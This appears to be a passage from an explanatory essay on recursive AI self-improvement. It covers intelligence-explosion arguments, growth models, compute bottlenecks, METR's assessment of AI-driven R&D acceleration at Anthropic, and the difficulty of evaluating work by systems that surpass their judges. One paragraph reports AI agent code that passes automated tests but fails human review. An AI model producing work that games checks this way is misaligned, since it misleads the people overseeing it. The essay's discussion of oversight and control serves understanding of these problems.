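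Rising scores alone don't show that a system has become a better improver. Suppose an early version raises an agent's score from 20 to 30, and a later version raises another agent's from 50 to 55. The later version may still be the better improver, because the second agent had fewer easy gains left. A fair comparison, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test, gives both versions the same starting agent and budget, then scores the resulting agents on an independent test. In their audit of 114 studies, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only 4 of those had compared an earlier and a later version this way. Of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, only 22% had run the whole process more than once and independently tested the results.

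### Which "self" improves?

The loops in these experiments are small enough to draw on one page, but at an AI company, hundreds of people and many thousands of model instances may contribute to the next model. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is in such a case.

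The system that improves itself could be a whole line of models, much as we say that a family has grown richer over three generations, or it could be the company that develops them. It can't be the instance that writes the code, which may stop running an hour later, or the current model, whose parameters don't change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes close to counting the company, since it says that recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers. Genewein and colleagues say that "self" only means that the process feeds back into itself.

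This broad reading is reasonable, but it makes self-improvement very common. A chip company whose engineers use last year's computers to design next year's chips would qualify, and would have qualified decades ago. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that developers have for years used older models to help build newer ones.

How much a system has improved itself depends on where we draw its boundary. Suppose a company's researchers could raise a model's score by 10 points in a year without AI, its models could raise it by 2 points without people, and together they raise it by 25. The company has improved its product by 25 points, but the models alone would have improved it by only 2. Anyone who claims that AI is improving itself should therefore specify what people did, or what happened when they stopped.

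Salvaggio doubts that the loop could work without people. He compares a closed system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, and argues that copies with the same training lack the variety needed to find new directions. The comparison fits a model that grades its own essays better than it fits AlphaEvolve, because running a program brings in information that the model did not have. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar "evaluation problem", in which self-improvement could stall or go wrong if tests and feedback don't improve as fast as the systems being evaluated.

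### Four places for self-improvement in the concept

Self-improvement could be part of the definition of a machine that outperforms every expert team, a consequence of that definition, a way to build such a machine, or a test for recognising one.

Self-improvement shouldn't be part of the definition, because a machine could outperform all human teams at every intellectual task without ever improving itself. Its owners might never let it alter an AI system, including its own parameters, and might ignore every design it suggests. The repaired definition gives both sides the same tools, so the machine and a team of AI researchers could each submit a design on paper, and the machine's would be at least as good. The machine must be able to design AI systems, since that is an intellectual task, but the definition doesn't require anyone to use that ability.

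If the owners instead removed the ability itself, the machine would no longer meet the definition. Removing only that ability could be difficult, because AI design draws on mathematics, statistics and programming, which the machine needs for other work.

A system might improve itself very quickly, but only at chess. It would keep finding better ways to learn chess, and each new method would help it find the next one sooner. This would be recursive self-improvement even in Yudkowsky's strict sense, but the system couldn't do other tasks, such as translating a menu. Fast self-improvement is therefore a poor test of general ability unless we also ask what the system is getting better at.

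The example works only if the system's method of improvement is narrow too. It might try small random changes to its chess program and keep those that win more games. If it instead read its own code, worked out why it was losing and wrote a new learning algorithm, it would have considerable skill at programming and research, and it would be odd to call it good only at chess. Most systems built since 2025 are of this second type. They run on general language models, which gave them their breadth before any self-improvement began.

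Self-improvement is one possible route to a machine that outperforms the best human teams, but not the only one. Genewein and colleagues describe three others: more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of cooperating agents. Several of these could happen at once. Human engineers could in principle build the whole machine themselves, and it would then be able to design AI systems even though it had played no part in its own development.

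## Whether skill at building AI leads to skill at everything

AI companies already use AI for part of the work of improving AI. According to an influential argument, once machines do this work better than people, they will soon do everything better. Most writers trace the argument to I. J. Good, but Good started from a machine that was already better than people at everything. His reasoning in 1965 was roughly this:

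1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as people could keep it under control.

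Good therefore argued from skill at everything to skill at design, while people today usually argue in the opposite direction. They start with a machine that is better than people at AI research and conclude that it, or its successors, will surpass people at law, medicine and everything else. That conclusion needs the extra premise that progress in AI research brings progress in the other fields too.

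Even Good's argument has a gap between steps 3 and 4. Suppose the best human designers have an ability of 100 and build a machine with an ability of 110. It designs better than they do, so it should build something better than 110, perhaps 115. The next machine might reach 117.5 and the one after that 118.75. If the gains keep halving, each machine builds a better one, but none reaches 120.

### Chalmers's version

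The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap with an explicit assumption in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His "proportionality thesis" is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can build a successor 10% more able than itself, the scores in the example become 110, 121 and 133, and the 25th machine passes 1,000.

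In support, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their abilities was fairly small, but Turing helped invent the computer, while the average person would have invented nothing important.

Chalmers also gave a version that doesn't treat intelligence as a single quantity. Suppose that having more of some capacity G, most obviously skill at AI design, makes a system proportionately better at building systems with more G. Suppose also that another capacity H, such as legal reasoning, tends to rise when G does. An explosion in G then produces an explosion in H. Chalmers recognised that the link between G and H might fail and called this a "correlation obstacle". His argument could therefore fail if skill at AI design stops amplifying itself, or if it grows without improving much else.

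### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, disputes the growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence would be extraordinary, so the claim needs strong evidence, which its defenders haven't provided. He considers the Turing example too local because it compares two people at one moment in history, which is weak evidence about whether the thirtieth round of improvement would go as well as the first.

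He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly steady improvement. Finally, a process can't run much faster than its slowest essential step, and chips and energy are limited.

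The usual reply to the chip example is that people had to recruit and train those extra researchers. If AI systems do the research, better AI also means more and better researchers. Progress can then speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty.

In chess, how fast programs seem to improve depends on the scale. If a program gains 400 Elo points every decade, its rating rises steadily, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent, such as a program from 1990, multiply by ten each decade. Whether that counts as slow progress depends on what we want from the program.

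Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer, especially when the slow step is running experiments on scarce chips. But even if he is right about all of this, a machine could still come to outperform the best expert teams, because steady progress would eventually produce one too. An intelligence explosion would mainly change how soon that happened and how much warning people had.

### When each doubling comes faster than the last

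Economists have turned the disagreement about ideas and researchers into a formula. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and the company never buys another chip. Then

growth rate of A = c × A^(b(r − 1))

- A is software efficiency, or how much useful AI work the company gets from its chips.
- c is a constant that sets the initial speed.
- b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the next 1% improvement takes 2^b times as much effective research.
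- r is the returns to research, the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

When A doubles, the AI researchers also become 2^(br) times as productive. With b = 1 and r = 1.2, the next doubling is twice as hard, but the researchers get 2.3 times as much done, so it takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. With r = 0.7, they get only 1.62 times as much done, so each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last.

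The table shows what happens with b = 1 if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 78 months | 30 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. Even at r = 0.7, that happens within 30 years with no new chips, so a value below 1 rules out an explosion but still allows a great deal of progress. At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, which is physically impossible, so r would have to fall below 1 at some point.

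To estimate r, researchers compare past gains in efficiency with the research effort behind them. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence and concluded that r could well be above 1. The data are poor because AI companies rarely publish how many people work on what. If efficiency doubled six times while cumulative effort doubled five times, r would be 1.2, but if effort had doubled six and a half times, r would be 0.92. An error of that size in measuring effort can therefore change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

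These estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so they aren't direct evidence of how productive AI systems will be as researchers.

### Scarce computing power

The formula assumes that more thinking produces proportionately more research. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a better idea for a training method is of little use until someone tests it. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

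One standard way to model this is

research output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is the amount of thinking, C is the computing power for experiments, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. Suppose L and C both start at 1, and AI then multiplies the thinking by 100 while the number of chips stays the same. With ρ = 0.5, output rises to about 30. With ρ = −1, it rises to only 1.98, and even an infinite amount of thinking could not raise it above 2.

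In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily thinking can replace computing power in AI research. In their basic model, it could do so very easily. In a second model, which accounted for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the newest models, each was of little use without the other.

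People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that better software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If the company learns to train the same model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many. This argument holds if results from small models carry over to large ones. But if a company has to test its ideas on the largest models it can train, each experiment will still take up most of its chips, however efficient the software becomes.

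### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, the organization that measures time horizons. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the findings at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, headcount and spending on agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

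METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is the main measurement quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

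METR's staff are less certain than this interval implies, and wrote that they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The measurement also includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest of these models, was 1.7.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which METR calls very uncertain, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI. If that is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

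The result surprised some well-informed people. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. It also says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

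AI companies give METR access to their models, but METR takes no payment for its assessments. This makes its judgment more credible than a company's claim about itself, though readers still have to take much of it on trust.

METR also thinks it may have overstated the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the faster progress might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and not extend to "messy" ones. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR may instead have understated the acceleration if further automation is already speeding up the work again.

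*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant gain in research speed from AI but put it below a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

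In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls in October, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's.

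There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. In an experiment with early-2025 AI tools, METR found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, the company as a whole might be only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the total time would fall to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of what it was. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that as Claude produced more of the company's code, the people who review it became the bottleneck.

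Favaro and Clark also report three direct tests of Claude as a researcher. The results get less impressive as the tasks get less well defined.

The clearest task was to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible without changing its results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Favaro and Clark warn that the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't mean real training would get 52 times faster.

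In the second test, a group of Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The baseline is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between them the strong model closes under the weak model's supervision. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. If the baseline were 60 and the ceiling 80, the strong model would have scored 64.6 with the humans' methods and 79.4 with the agents'.

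The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring rule. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products.

The third test measured judgment. Favaro and Clark collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

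A researcher doesn't know in advance whether a moment is good or bad. Always following the model's advice would help at the bad moments and hurt at the good ones, so the researcher would do worse overall if good moments were common enough.

The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" means AL4 on a scale that Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes as running from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

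In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Its next target is an AI researcher, planned for March 2028.

### Does the faster pace sustain itself?

Ramez Naam doubts that huge numbers of agents would create superintelligence or that humans will lose control of the pace of AI research. In a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, he uses OpenAI's own figures to show how much help its models still need. The models succeeded without human intervention on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they had an 80% success rate on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Mythos Preview had the same success rate on METR's coding tasks that would take a person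 three hours.

This doesn't contradict OpenAI's announcement, since an intern has a supervisor, but it matters for a loop without people. If a project has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 86% of the time, it will complete all 20 without a mistake only 5% of the time. If it could recognise each failure and retry once with the same chance of success, it would finish 67% of the time. Reliable checking can therefore make almost as much difference as a better model. The figures stop in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they may already be out of date.

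Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each improvement in AI leads to further improvements only a tenth to a fifth as large. An initial gain of 10 points would then bring another 1 to 2 points, then 0.1 to 0.4, and so on, for a total of about 11 to 12.5, so the loop would speed up progress but not sustain itself.

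Naam wrote this two months before METR published its study. If he had known that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, he might have given a higher estimate. But a faster pace doesn't by itself mean that progress is self-sustaining. Suppose an AI tool doubles a company's research speed once and never improves. With r = 0.7 and a fixed number of chips, the pace would return to its original level after a little more than three further doublings of efficiency, because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

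To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve, and how much of the rise comes from extra chips. METR has only one year of faster progress to study. It saw no evidence of important bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, and sees a significant risk of further acceleration. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and is not confident in its conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the details.

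thezvi goes further and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Extrapolating the share of work that AI leads is especially risky, because the easiest tasks to automate usually come first. A company could go from 26% to 90% quickly and then spend years on the rest, and by Amdahl's law the rest would increasingly set the pace.

### From AI research to other fields

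If the loop sustains itself and machines become far better than people at AI research, Favaro and Clark expect the machines' skills to transfer to the rest of science. This could happen in two ways.

AI research could require skills that are useful in other fields. A system that can design a fair experiment and notice a flaw in its own statistics should be able to do the same in biology once it has learned the subject.

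The research could also produce better learning methods. If a new training method needs only a tenth as many examples, a field with 1,000 documented cases becomes about as easy to learn as one with 10,000 used to be. Law and medicine would benefit even if nobody had them in mind when developing the method.

But some improvements work only where a computer can score millions of attempts. A better way to generate and test programs may not help someone negotiate a peace treaty. The kind of improvement behind Anthropic's faster progress therefore matters a great deal, but the company chose not to reveal it. METR's measurement can't show which kind it was either, because it mainly covers tasks that are easy to check.

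Naam expects superhuman ability in what he calls highly verifiable domains, such as chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming. There, a machine can generate unlimited practice material and check its answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. He doesn't think superhuman skill at mathematics automatically brings superhuman judgment elsewhere.

Much of AI research is on the favourable side of this line, while many other fields are only partly so:

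| Field | What a computer can check at once | What finally shows whether the work was good |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | whether a program runs faster or a test score rises | performance in use, often within weeks |
| Law | whether the cited cases exist | court rulings, often years later |
| Business strategy | whether the budget adds up | sales, and what competitors do |
| Laboratory science | whether a theory fits existing data | new experiments, at the speed of cells or animals |

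A machine could outperform a team of lawyers at everything in the second column and still give worse advice on whether to settle a case. A smarter machine may need fewer experiments, but Favaro and Clark accept that no amount of intelligence can reveal early what a drug does over decades of use.

### Scoring work that is better than the judge's

Experts can correct a machine while it is worse than they are, but once it surpasses them, they may not be able to tell its best answers from its mistakes. This is the hard part of what Google DeepMind's researchers call the evaluation problem.

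The rules of Go determine who wins, so a machine's play can be judged without relying on expert opinion. When AlphaGo played a surprising move against Lee Sedol in 2016, several expert commentators suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win the game. If a machine proposes a legal argument that no experienced lawyer would use, and a panel of lawyers marks it down, the panel may be right or may be repeating the commentators' error. If the machine is then trained on those marks, it will learn to argue like the panel.

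Waiting for real outcomes avoids the panel's prejudices, but outcomes are noisy. Suppose one adviser's strategies succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%. A researcher would need to follow nearly 400 companies advised by each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If success takes three years to judge, the machine being tested would be three years old when the comparison ended.

Automatic tests are faster than manual review but can miss important problems. In 2025, METR found that an AI agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Training on the tests alone would have rewarded code that the reviewers rejected. The reviewers could see the problems because they were still better than the AI at judging code.

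Claude's work on weak supervisors tried to solve this problem, since a person supervising a superhuman machine is also a weak supervisor. Researchers could tell that the agents had closed 97% of the gap only because they had the correct answers, which they used to find the upper score. Nobody has those answers for a task on which the machine surpasses every expert. A method that works on tasks people can check might fail on tasks they can't, and the agents' method already had trouble when researchers moved it to larger models.

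Superhuman skill is still possible in fields where performance is hard to score. Students sometimes surpass their teachers at law or strategy, even though nobody could grade their work perfectly. They learn partly from weak evidence, such as an opponent's unexpected reply, and partly from noticing contradictions in their own views. A machine could do the same with far more cases than any person could read. Experts can also train a machine to a level somewhat above their own by rating its answers.

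It is unknown how far above the experts' own level such training could take a machine. If experts can reliably recognise work up to 10% better than their own, but no better than that, training on their judgments will stall at about that level unless the machine helps them become better judges. AI research could contribute to that too, for example by building systems that find flaws in an argument and explain them to a person. But someone would have to evaluate such a system to know whether it was finding the important flaws.
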